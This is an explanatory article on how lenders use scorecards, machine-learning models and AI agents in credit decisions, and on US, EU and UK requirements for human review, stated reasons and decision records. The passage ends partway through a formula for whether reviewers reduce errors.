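# Human review of automated credit decisions, and recording or reconstructing the reasons for them

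## How a credit decision is made and what its rationale consists of

A credit decision is a lender's choice to grant, refuse, price, limit, reduce or withdraw credit for a person or a business. Loan officers used to make that choice by reading a file and judging the case themselves. Over the last several decades, lenders have shifted much of the work to scoring models, which rank applicants by how likely they are to default. Some lenders now also use language models and software agents that read a borrower's documents and write up the case. Often this software only produces a recommendation, which a rule or a person then makes final.

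A lender that works this way has to place people where their review can change an outcome. It also has to be able to explain a given decision months or years later to the applicant, a court or an examiner (an official from a supervisory agency who inspects a lender's decisions and controls). Both are hard without knowing which step produced what, so it helps to follow one application from beginning to end.

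### One application, from the form to the file

A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for a personal loan and fills in a form with her income, job, housing costs and the amount she wants. The bank then obtains her report from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on borrowers. Lenders usually send the bureaus new data every month, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the manual that examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, use for credit card lending. The chapter contains text from March 2007.

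Software uses the form and the report to calculate factors such as utilisation, the balance owed divided by the credit limit. Errors can enter at this step even when the model is sound. For example, the FDIC notes that when a lender does not report credit limits to the bureau, the scoring model may use the highest balance ever drawn instead. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $3,000 limit, and who has never owed more than $1,000, would then appear to be using 90% of her credit rather than 30%.

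The bank in the example scores her with a scorecard, a table that awards points for each factor. A higher total means lower risk.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Use of existing credit lines | 40 |
| Payment record | 45 |
| Debt relative to income | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 50 |
| **Total** | **190** |

The bank then applies its policy rules, which are separate from the model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit drew up from discussions with banks, mentions lenders that reject every applicant with a bankruptcy in the past two years. Such a rule applies whatever the applicant's score. This applicant triggers none of the bank's rules, so the system's recommendation depends on her score. She scored 190 and the bank's cutoff is 200, so the system recommends refusal. The bank's management chose that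 cutoff according to how much risk it wanted to carry, so the cutoff is as much a part of the explanation of her refusal as anything in her credit report.

Her score also falls inside the referral band, the range around the cutoff where applications go to a person. At this bank the band runs from 180 to 220. The system automatically refuses an applicant with 175 points and approves one with 225. At 205 it would recommend approval, but a person would still review the application. Lenders define the middle range in different ways. In an illustration from FinRegLab, a lender automatically approves applicants with a credit score of 700 or more, rejects those below 600, and may do further analysis on those in between, for whom there is no recommendation. The FDIC describes card lenders that use two scores, each with its own cutoff, and treat applicants who pass one and fail the other as a grey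 area.

A reviewer now opens the file. He can ask for a payslip, correct an error, and either accept the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. If he accepts it, the refusal becomes final and the bank sends the applicant a notice. US law calls such a refusal an adverse action and requires the lender to state the principal reasons for it. The bank also keeps a decision record, the stored file for this one decision. A full record holds the inputs, the versions of the model and the rules, the output, the reasons and what the people involved did, but a bank may keep much less.

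A credit decision can determine the interest rate or credit limit as well as whether to lend. In FinRegLab's examples, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6% and one with a score of 660 gets it at 6.7%, while a high scorer gets a card limit of $10,000 and a low scorer gets $1,000. Lenders also keep scoring existing customers, and may cut a limit or close an account when a score drops. All of these are consequential credit decisions, and a person may be involved in any of them or in none. Card underwriting can be automated, judgmental or a combination of the two (FDIC, 2024). FinRegLab warns against testing a model in isolation, because the test will not show how far the surrounding rules and people limit or override the model's output.

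### Three kinds of recommender

How much the bank can say about the 190 depends on the kind of system that produced it.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", and a points scorecard fits that description better than anything that came after it. Modellers typically take a set of past loans and fit a logistic regression, an equation of the form

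log(odds of repaying) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is a factor and each b its weight. They then rescale the terms into points. Because the terms simply add, 40 points for use of credit lines are 40 points whatever the other factors look like, and anyone with the table can redo the sum by hand. The cost is accuracy. Traditional models assume fairly stable relationships between inputs and default, FinRegLab explains, and their developers tend to leave out inputs that correlate with one another, although credit data are full of them. Developers can build separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers, but most such models have fewer than a dozen groups.

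A machine-learning model can combine factors in more complex ways than a simple sum. One common type builds many decision trees, each of which splits past borrowers into groups by one factor after another (for example, by high or low utilisation, then by whether they have a late payment), and combines the trees' predictions. This lets the model pick up patterns that depend on context. In FinRegLab's examples, a recent late payment on a rarely used credit line may be a much weaker sign of default than one on a line the borrower uses all the time, and people with average utilisation may be safer than both those who almost never borrow and those close to their limits.

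Such a model has no table in which to look up the 40, because the effect of utilisation depends on everything else in the file. To name the factors behind one person's score, lenders often run a second calculation, called an attribution method, which divides the output among the inputs. Many use Shapley values, which average how much adding a given factor to the possible combinations of the others changes the output. Banks train their underwriting models offline on a fixed dataset, and the model then stays unchanged until developers release an update. This helps the lender, because a version number identifies one exact calculation.

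A language model takes in instructions and documents and generates a reply piece by piece, with the probabilities for each piece depending on all the text so far. An agent is software that lets such a model act in steps, such as fetching a filing, running a calculation or handing the result to another agent. McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, an article from a consultancy that advises banks on these projects, describes a layered design for company loans. One layer of agents takes in annual reports and filings, calculates the key figures and drafts a narrative. Another checks each step for missing data, faulty logic and policy breaches, and a further layer compiles the draft for a credit officer to validate. The output is prose, perhaps with a proposed rating or loan amount. It contains no points, and any explanation in it is more generated text, which may not match what drove the conclusion.

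The recommendation on the invented applicant's personal loan likely comes from a scorecard or a machine-learning model. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI to underwrite consumer credit, because of concerns that they cannot manage its risks effectively in underwriting.

### Three answers to "why?"

Ask the bank why it refused her and there are three different answers to be had, all of which people call the rationale.

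One is what drove the system's output: her data, the four factors and their points, the scorecard version, the cutoff of 200.

Another is the short list of reasons in the notice. US guidance disfavours giving more than four or five reasons, according to FinRegLab, and does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor mattered. Some lenders also merge technical factors into broader ones, so that late payments now and late payments over the last six months are listed together as recent delinquencies. Even with a scorecard, turning points into reasons takes some judgement. The applicant's lowest score is the forty points for her use of credit lines, but that does not make it the main reason, because most other applicants may score low there too. Her points therefore have to be compared with a benchmark. The guidance describes two ways of comparing an applicant with others and permits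 other methods that give substantially similar results.

The reviewer may also have his own reasons. Suppose he agreed to the refusal because the applicant's payslip showed a contract that ends in two months. The 190 points don't reflect that. If the bank's software fills in the notice from the scorecard, she will read about her card balances but not the contract. If the reviewer typed only "agree", anyone who opens the file next year won't learn about the contract either.

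Strictly speaking, a rationale is the data, rules and factors that actually produced an outcome. The points and the cutoff are the rationale for the recommendation. If the contract influenced the reviewer, it is part of the rationale for the decision. The notice is a statement about the rationale and can be wrong. A stated reason is faithful when it matches what produced the output.

In company lending, all of this tends to be combined in one document, the credit memorandum, which sets out the case for a loan. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) argues that a good memorandum is evidence of human judgement because it explains which risks matter, how the lender mitigates them and why the structure suits the borrower. When an AI agent writes the first draft, a paragraph that reads like the banker's reasoning may be the system's output, even though it carries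 the banker's name.

### Recording, reconstruction and the place of the person

A lender can record the basis of a recommendation when the system makes it, or reconstruct it later from whatever information survives. To record the rationale for the 190-point applicant, the bank would save the four factor values, the points, the scorecard version, the cutoff and band in force that day, and the recommendation to refuse. To reconstruct it, someone might take an old copy of her credit report and the current scorecard and try to reproduce the score of 190. If they got 197 instead, they could not tell from the number alone whether the bank had since revised its points or the data differed from what the system used.

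Replay, the strictest kind of reconstruction, means running the same model version on the same stored inputs. With a scorecard, it should return exactly 190. Replay works only if somebody saved the inputs and the model version, and it reconstructs only the system's part of the decision, not what the reviewer was thinking.

A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the lender uses it, while a human on the loop monitors a running system and can intervene. The invented bank may well have both. A reviewer would handle every application between 180 and 220 points, and the rest would have, at most, someone who watches the approval rates and can halt the system. An applicant with 175 points could therefore receive a refusal before anyone has looked at her file.

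Writers on banking use the term "human in the loop" loosely. McKinsey says that someone should always supervise the agents and calls that person a human in the loop. But in the same article it expects agents to make instant credit decisions in simpler, lower-risk cases, where the supervisor would be a human on the loop.

### AI in loan files in 2026

At the invented bank, the system scores an application and then a person reads it. Reporting from 2026 suggests that in company lending, software now also does much of the reading and writing.

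DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced in August that it was giving agents to around 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, after a pilot with 150 employees. The agents perform more than 70 tasks, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, and combine annual reports, industry research and internal records into a first draft of the credit memorandum. DBS says that memoranda and related work can take up as much as 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that time by at least 30%. The Business Times, which interviewed the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, reports that the credit manager reviews the draft and makes the final decision. The Asian Banker also notes that DBS does not describe the agents as making the credit decision. The figures DBS has given are about time, but how often credit managers reach a different conclusion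 from the draft would be more informative.

In a bolder claim, Deutsche Bank's technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, says in Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* that a project live since the summer has cut the time for decisions on some smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, and for some decisions for multinationals from months to weeks. This too is a bank's account of its own project, and she does not say there who approves the loans. If a decision takes minutes, a person has little time to read the file.

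This is consistent with FinRegLab's view that generative AI is rare in underwriting, since its framework covers consumer credit and the models that set approvals, amounts and prices. The agents at DBS prepare a file for someone else to decide on. It is unclear how long preparation and decision will stay separate. The Legal 500, writing for lenders' lawyers, says that AI may have scored, risk-rated and benchmarked a company before its banker speaks to it, often without anyone having formally added the tool to the credit policy or to the bank's inventory of models. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported the same thing two days later, in such similar terms that it may not be independent evidence.

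The Legal 500 supports this with a hypothetical but plausible scenario. A bank buys a tool that enters borrowers' accounts into a standard format. The tool later starts to flag how close a borrower is to breaching its loan conditions, then to draft passages of the memorandum. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and eventually the risk ratings change with its output. Because nobody decided to make the tool part of the credit decision, there was no reason to record which version influenced each rating.

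## What the law requires: a person, reasons and records

The bank in that scenario never decided what to record about its tool, and it was not free to decide all of it. Laws on lending and data protection set minimum requirements for human involvement in credit decisions, the reasons lenders must give borrowers, and the records lenders must keep.

The legal minimum varies widely by jurisdiction. In the United States, a lender can refuse credit without anyone looking at the application, as long as it gives specific reasons. In the European Union, a consumer can insist that a person intervene, and from December 2027 lenders will also need trained staff to oversee AI that scores individuals. The United Kingdom has kept the right to human intervention but made it easier for lenders to automate decisions.

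| Law | Must a person take part? | What reasons does the lender owe? | What must it keep, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No | The specific principal reasons for an adverse action, plus score and bureau details if it used a credit report | The application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice: 25 months for consumers, 12 months for small businesses, often less for larger ones |
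| EU law now in force | Yes, if the consumer asks | An explanation of the assessment and of how her data led to the result | No single period; personal data only for as long as the lender needs them |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, trained staff must oversee the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| UK data protection law | Yes, if the borrower asks and no person was meaningfully involved | Information about the decision | No single period; personal data only for as long as the lender needs them |

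### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Two federal texts govern most refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Neither requires a person to take part in the decision. The bank in the example breaks no federal rule when its system turns down the applicant with 175 points before anyone has opened the file, but it still owes that applicant reasons for the refusal.

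A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it can put the reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Either way, the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. So the bank has to tell the applicant with 190 points which factors held her score down, not just that she needed 200.

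Where the reasons must come from depends on how the lender reached its refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, covers four cases. If a scoring system alone refused the applicant, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one just because the applicant would find it odd. If a policy rule automatically rejected the applicant over a bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If a loan officer refused the applicant on judgement, the reasons must be things in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If the applicant's score fell in a grey band (the commentary's name for a referral band) and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

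If the reviewer refused the applicant with 190 points because her contract ends in two months, a notice that the bank's software fills in from the scorecard alone does not comply. A reviewer who types only "agree" therefore doesn't give the bank the information it needs to write a lawful notice.

Language models do not fit well into Regulation B's two categories of credit evaluation. The regulation recognises statistically sound credit scoring systems, which a lender must develop from data on past applicants and periodically revalidate, and treats every other method as judgmental. A general-purpose language model that reads a file and recommends refusal is probably "judgmental", even though nobody exercised any judgement. For judgmental methods, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to what the person making the decision reviewed, but there is no such person if an agent refuses an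 application by itself.

The CFPB has addressed algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that lenders may not rely on a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 said that they may not tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when the real reason is something else. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its status first. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which apply regardless of the circulars and make no exception for complex models.

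A separate CFPB rule in 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a policy that applied the same test to everyone but excluded far more people of one race or sex, unless the lender had a good enough business reason. Lenders now have less incentive to test their models for such effects and keep the results. They must still state their reasons, and intentional discrimination is still illegal. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims.

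### Prices, limits and credit reports

Regulation B covers cuts to an existing customer's credit limit as well as refusals of credit. But a lender owes no reasons if it changes the terms for substantially all accounts of a certain type, or if it acts because the customer has defaulted, fallen behind or stopped using the account.

The law leaves a bigger gap on pricing. Suppose a borrower asks for a mortgage at 6%, the bank offers 6.7%, and she accepts. Under Regulation B, she has accepted a counteroffer, so the bank has taken no adverse action and does not have to explain the higher rate.

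The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit bureaus and those who use their reports, fills part of the gap. A lender that uses a credit report to set materially worse terms than many other customers get must tell the borrower, or use an alternative such as giving all applicants their credit scores. When a lender refuses an applicant partly or wholly because of a report, it must name the bureau, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

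Those key factors do not replace the principal reasons under Regulation B. For example, late payments may have lowered the bureau's score while the bank refused the loan because of the applicant's income, and she should learn about both.

### What US lenders must keep

For consumer credit, Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, the notice, the statement of reasons and any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application. It must keep them for 25 months after it notifies the applicant, and longer if it learns that an agency is investigating it.

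The phrase about other recorded information is broad enough to cover a reviewer's notes and arguably a summary that an agent wrote for him. But Regulation B does not list the model version, the cutoff in force that day or a language model's instructions. A bank might therefore keep everything the regulation lists and still be unable to reproduce the score of 190.

Twenty-five months is also shorter than the time applicants have to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is up to five years after the violation. A bank that deletes its files as soon as Regulation B allows may have to defend a refusal in the fourth year with no record of how it made the decision.

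Companies get much less protection. If a business has annual revenue of $1 million or less, the lender must keep the file for 12 months. For a larger business, the lender can discard the file after 60 days unless the business asks in writing for the reasons or for the records to be kept, in which case the period is again 12 months. A larger business also gets a written statement of reasons only if it asks for one. Yet banks such as DBS and Deutsche Bank have been introducing AI in large corporate lending, so the legal duty to record is weakest where a software agent is most likely to have written part of the file.

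### Guidance on scoring models

On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies that supervise banks replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk, the risk that a bank acts on a model that is wrong or misused. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The new guidance covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as products from outside vendors. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A logistic regression scorecard or a machine-learning model would normally qualify. A fixed rule that rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy does not, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules that aren't based on such theories.

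They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of those systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The same bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

The new guidance is not binding. The OCC tells banks that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly more cautiously, stating that failing to follow the guidance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose use of models is unusually heavy or complex.

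### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

The exclusion left examiners without a federal text on the systems that banks were starting to use in loan files. On 4 November the OCC published one, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. The title comes from an executive order published in October. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary drafting tools and chatbots. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC still refers examiners to the April guidance for conventional scoring models.

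Banks do not have to follow the framework, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that they aren't expected to assess themselves against it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Still, it is the best available guide to what an OCC examiner will ask about, and the law firms that have written about it mostly advise banks to read it that way.

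The main idea is that controls should grow with the harm a failure could do, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Examiners can use an illustrative method to sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists the method's seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system comes from. The method has no compulsory formula for combining these factors and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

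The table summarises the tiers as they appear in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), with the examples closest to lending.

| Tier | Typical profile | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; high impact; difficult or impossible to reverse | Real-time credit decisions |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting |
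| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must review; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memoranda |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no customer or financial data; under full human control | Internal productivity tools |

An agent that summarises documents for a credit memorandum therefore belongs in Tier 3. If it also proposes a risk rating, and the credit officer nearly always adopts that rating, Tier 2 seems to fit better, even though the officer still signs. The bank may not notice the change, as with the formatting tool that gradually came to influence risk ratings. To address this drift, the framework's first component suggests that a bank define a system's purpose in testable terms and review it again before an internal research tool starts to affect decisions. Mayer Brown also points to a stricter passage, under which activity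 outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the output looks reasonable.

#### Human review and "a nominal click"

Because the tier depends partly on human involvement, a bank has an incentive to claim as much involvement as possible. Section 2.3 of the framework covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. The OCC uses both terms much as above, but specifies that a person on the loop needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the level of involvement may depend on the use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume.

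Differences in volume are easy to overlook because a reviewer who handles ten files a day may have the same job title and approve button as one who handles three hundred. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC recognises that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight, as can monitoring that leaves too little time to step in. A reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject, change or stop an action.

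Crowell & Moring quote the OCC as saying that banks should avoid reducing the human role to "a nominal click". They conclude that a bank may have to provide evidence of the oversight its risk assessment relies on, such as records of approvals and interventions. That seems right. If a bank puts its memorandum agent in Tier 3 because a credit officer must review every draft, an examiner will want to see drafts that officers corrected or rejected, since officers could sign every file without reading it.

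The OCC discloses in a footnote to its own framework that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Readers cannot tell from this how much the human changed.

#### Records, and what an examiner can do about them

Section 2.14, on documentation and auditability, belongs to a group of components the OCC calls assurance, which are meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. Regulation B preserves what a lender needs to answer an applicant, but an examiner may also want to know whether an agent stayed within its permissions or whether reviewers ever disagreed with it.

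The National Law Review article advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs and actions. This evidence includes inputs, sources, the agent's calls to other software, approvals, overrides and changes to the system. This is lawyers' advice on how to prepare, and the OCC has not required it. The records would go well beyond Regulation B's list and include much of what a bank needs to explain an agent's recommendation.

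Examiners have limited power to require any of it. Their strongest routine tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct. Under standards that the OCC and FDIC introduced on 2 November, two days before the framework came out, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring explain that neither a departure from the framework nor a possible future violation is enough by itself.

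If the invented bank's reviewers approve everything without reading it, they may be ignoring the OCC's advice, but no federal law required the bank to have reviewers. If the resulting notices give the wrong reasons, the bank has violated Regulation B. A poor review is likely to become a legal problem through the notice, or through losses large enough to count as a material financial risk.

The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, though other lenders may face similar questions from other regulators. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, issued its own AI framework in September. Crowell & Moring cite an October Reuters report that all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls.

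### The dispute over unexplained refusals

Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later in November. It argued that the OCC ignores the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms deny people credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

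The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) points out that one of the seven factors in the OCC's tiering method is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, and that the OCC gives adverse action notices as an example. The OCC also states that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Morrison Foerster's summary notes that a system's complexity and opacity may make outcomes harder to explain and violations harder to detect.

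The criticism is stronger when applied to what happens after an examiner finds that a bank can't explain its system's refusals. The examiner may put the system in a higher tier and look at it more closely, but the framework does not oblige the bank to stop using the system or to find out why it refused anyone. The OCC leaves that to existing law. This is reasonable for notices, because Regulation B already forbids a refusal without specific reasons. It is less reassuring for fair lending, because Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, so an examiner who sees that unexplained refusals fall mostly on one group has less law to apply than a year earlier.

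More human review would not solve this either. Reviewers can reject a recommendation they don't understand, but if they accept it and it influences the outcome, the bank still needs to know which factors produced the recommendation.

### The European Union: when a person has to step in

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

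Under Article 22, a lender may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the borrower, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on her consent, she can contest the decision, give her view and ask for a person to intervene. These rights belong to individuals, so a company that applies for a loan does not have them.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee approve whatever the system proposes. They said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

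The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it argued that the lender made any decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

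Under the ruling, how lenders actually use a score matters more than who formally makes the decision. If loan officers refuse almost everyone with a low score, the bureau can't claim that the officers are the real decision-makers. A lender's override rate could therefore become evidence in a legal dispute, though the Court did not say what rate would be too low. The case also concerned a score from an outside bureau, so a bank that builds its own scorecard would have to argue from the guidelines and the Court's reasoning.

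### What an EU explanation has to contain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

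The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

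Under Regulation B, a US lender can cite the applicant's balances as a reason for refusing her without explaining how they counted against her. In the EU, a useful answer to the same applicant might be that she would have reached 200 points if she had used less of her available credit. To give that answer, the bank needs to know how her score responds to a change in her data, so a list of the model's most important factors in general is not enough.

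An applicant may ask about a decision long after it was made. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping decision records. A lender has to be able to demonstrate that it handled personal data lawfully, but it may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to, so it can't store every credit file forever in case somebody asks. National rules and the time limits for lawsuits can justify a longer period.

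### The EU's new consumer credit rules

Since 20 November 2026, a revised consumer credit directive has given borrowers a right that is easier to use. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness using automated processing of her personal data, she can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

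Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so lenders and borrowers argue about whether a reviewer did enough. The directive's word "involves" means that it applies even if a reviewer did a thorough job, because the score was still part of the assessment. The applicant with 190 points could ask for a review even though a person had already read her file, and so could the applicant with 175, whose file nobody had read.

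A lender therefore needs one process for selecting applications to review before a decision and another for handling objections afterwards. The two are easy to confuse, but handling objections works poorly if the same reviewer sees the same screen with the same recommendation. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and companies have no rights under it.

### The AI Act and its deferred duties

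The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except for systems that detect fraud. It does not classify the scoring of companies as high-risk. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment this year deferred them to 2 December 2027.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own system is both. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people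 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This oversight requirement is stronger than anything in US federal law, but it does not entitle every applicant to have a person read her file before the lender decides. A bank could, in principle, comply by having staff monitor the system, as long as they could really intervene and the bank also met its duties under the GDPR and the consumer credit directive.

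Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires, and other laws may set longer periods. Regulation B sets a longer period of 25 months. The logs also need not include the reasons for a decision. A log might show that the system ran at 14:02 and returned a refusal, but not the utilisation figure it used.

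Finally, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, as the credit directive often will for ordinary consumer loans.

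### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK copied the GDPR into its own law when it left the EU, then loosened the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The relevant provisions took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer needs to rely on a contract, a law or explicit consent before it automates a significant decision, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. But it must give the borrower information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

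These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The UK dispute is therefore about what counts as "meaningful", rather than about "solely" as in the EU. A September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough. In the committee's view, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view of their own, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The report is a recommendation to government and does not change the law.

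Writing in a personal capacity, Tom Crick, the chief scientific adviser at a UK ministry, argues in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that a reviewer also needs real permission and practical power to act on his judgement in the time he has. At the invented bank, a reviewer might see at once that a refusal is wrong. But if he needs two managers' signatures to reverse it and only one click to accept it, the refusal may still stand.

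## Judging whether a person improves the decision

A reviewer who can easily reverse refusals is useful only if he reverses the right ones. Laws that call for human involvement rest on the assumption that the person improves the decision. Researchers have tested this on real loans, with mixed results. People tend to improve credit decisions when they have information about the borrower that the system lacks, or when conditions change faster than the lender can update its model. They tend to make decisions worse when they are tired, under pressure to approve more loans, or working through complicated numbers.

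The evidence therefore doesn't support putting a reviewer on every file just to reduce errors. A lender may want one for other reasons, such as giving applicants a hearing, but accuracy figures can't show whether those reasons are good.

### The case for a person on every file

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching oversight to risk, rates AI loan approval as high-risk and gives a loan officer or risk manager the final decision. That person handles borderline cases and can also pause the system if it turns out to be systematically biased.

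One argument for human review is that the data leave out relevant facts about the borrower. The framework's examples are a recent job change and temporary financial hardship. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples from loan officers' notes at a Chinese lender. One officer wrote that a client had a lawsuit pending but was the plaintiff, and another wrote that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. But an officer who knows a borrower's circumstances may also know the borrower personally and favour him. Two officers may also weigh the same fact differently.

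A related argument is that applicants deserve a hearing, in which they can explain or correct what is in the file. Hearings take time, and many reviewers never speak to the applicant. A reviewer who sees only the score and the credit report has no more facts than the system had, and has not given the applicant a hearing.

People can also catch mistakes that a model repeats, but this is mainly a reason to monitor the whole system rather than review individual files. A fault in a model or its data can affect thousands of files, while an officer with poor judgement affects only his own. Suppose the missing credit limit described earlier, which made 30% utilisation look like 90%, occurs in 300 of 10,000 files, and twenty reviewers share the work. Each reviewer gets about 15 faulty files among 500 and may never notice a pattern. Someone who looks at the results for all 10,000 has a better chance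 of noticing it.

The last argument is that someone should be answerable for the decision. This argument doesn't depend on catching errors, so it needs a different kind of evidence from the others.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Three rates determine whether review reduces errors. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and s the share of right recommendations that reviewers spoil by overriding them. Review then lowers the overall error rate by

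e × c − (1 − e) × s

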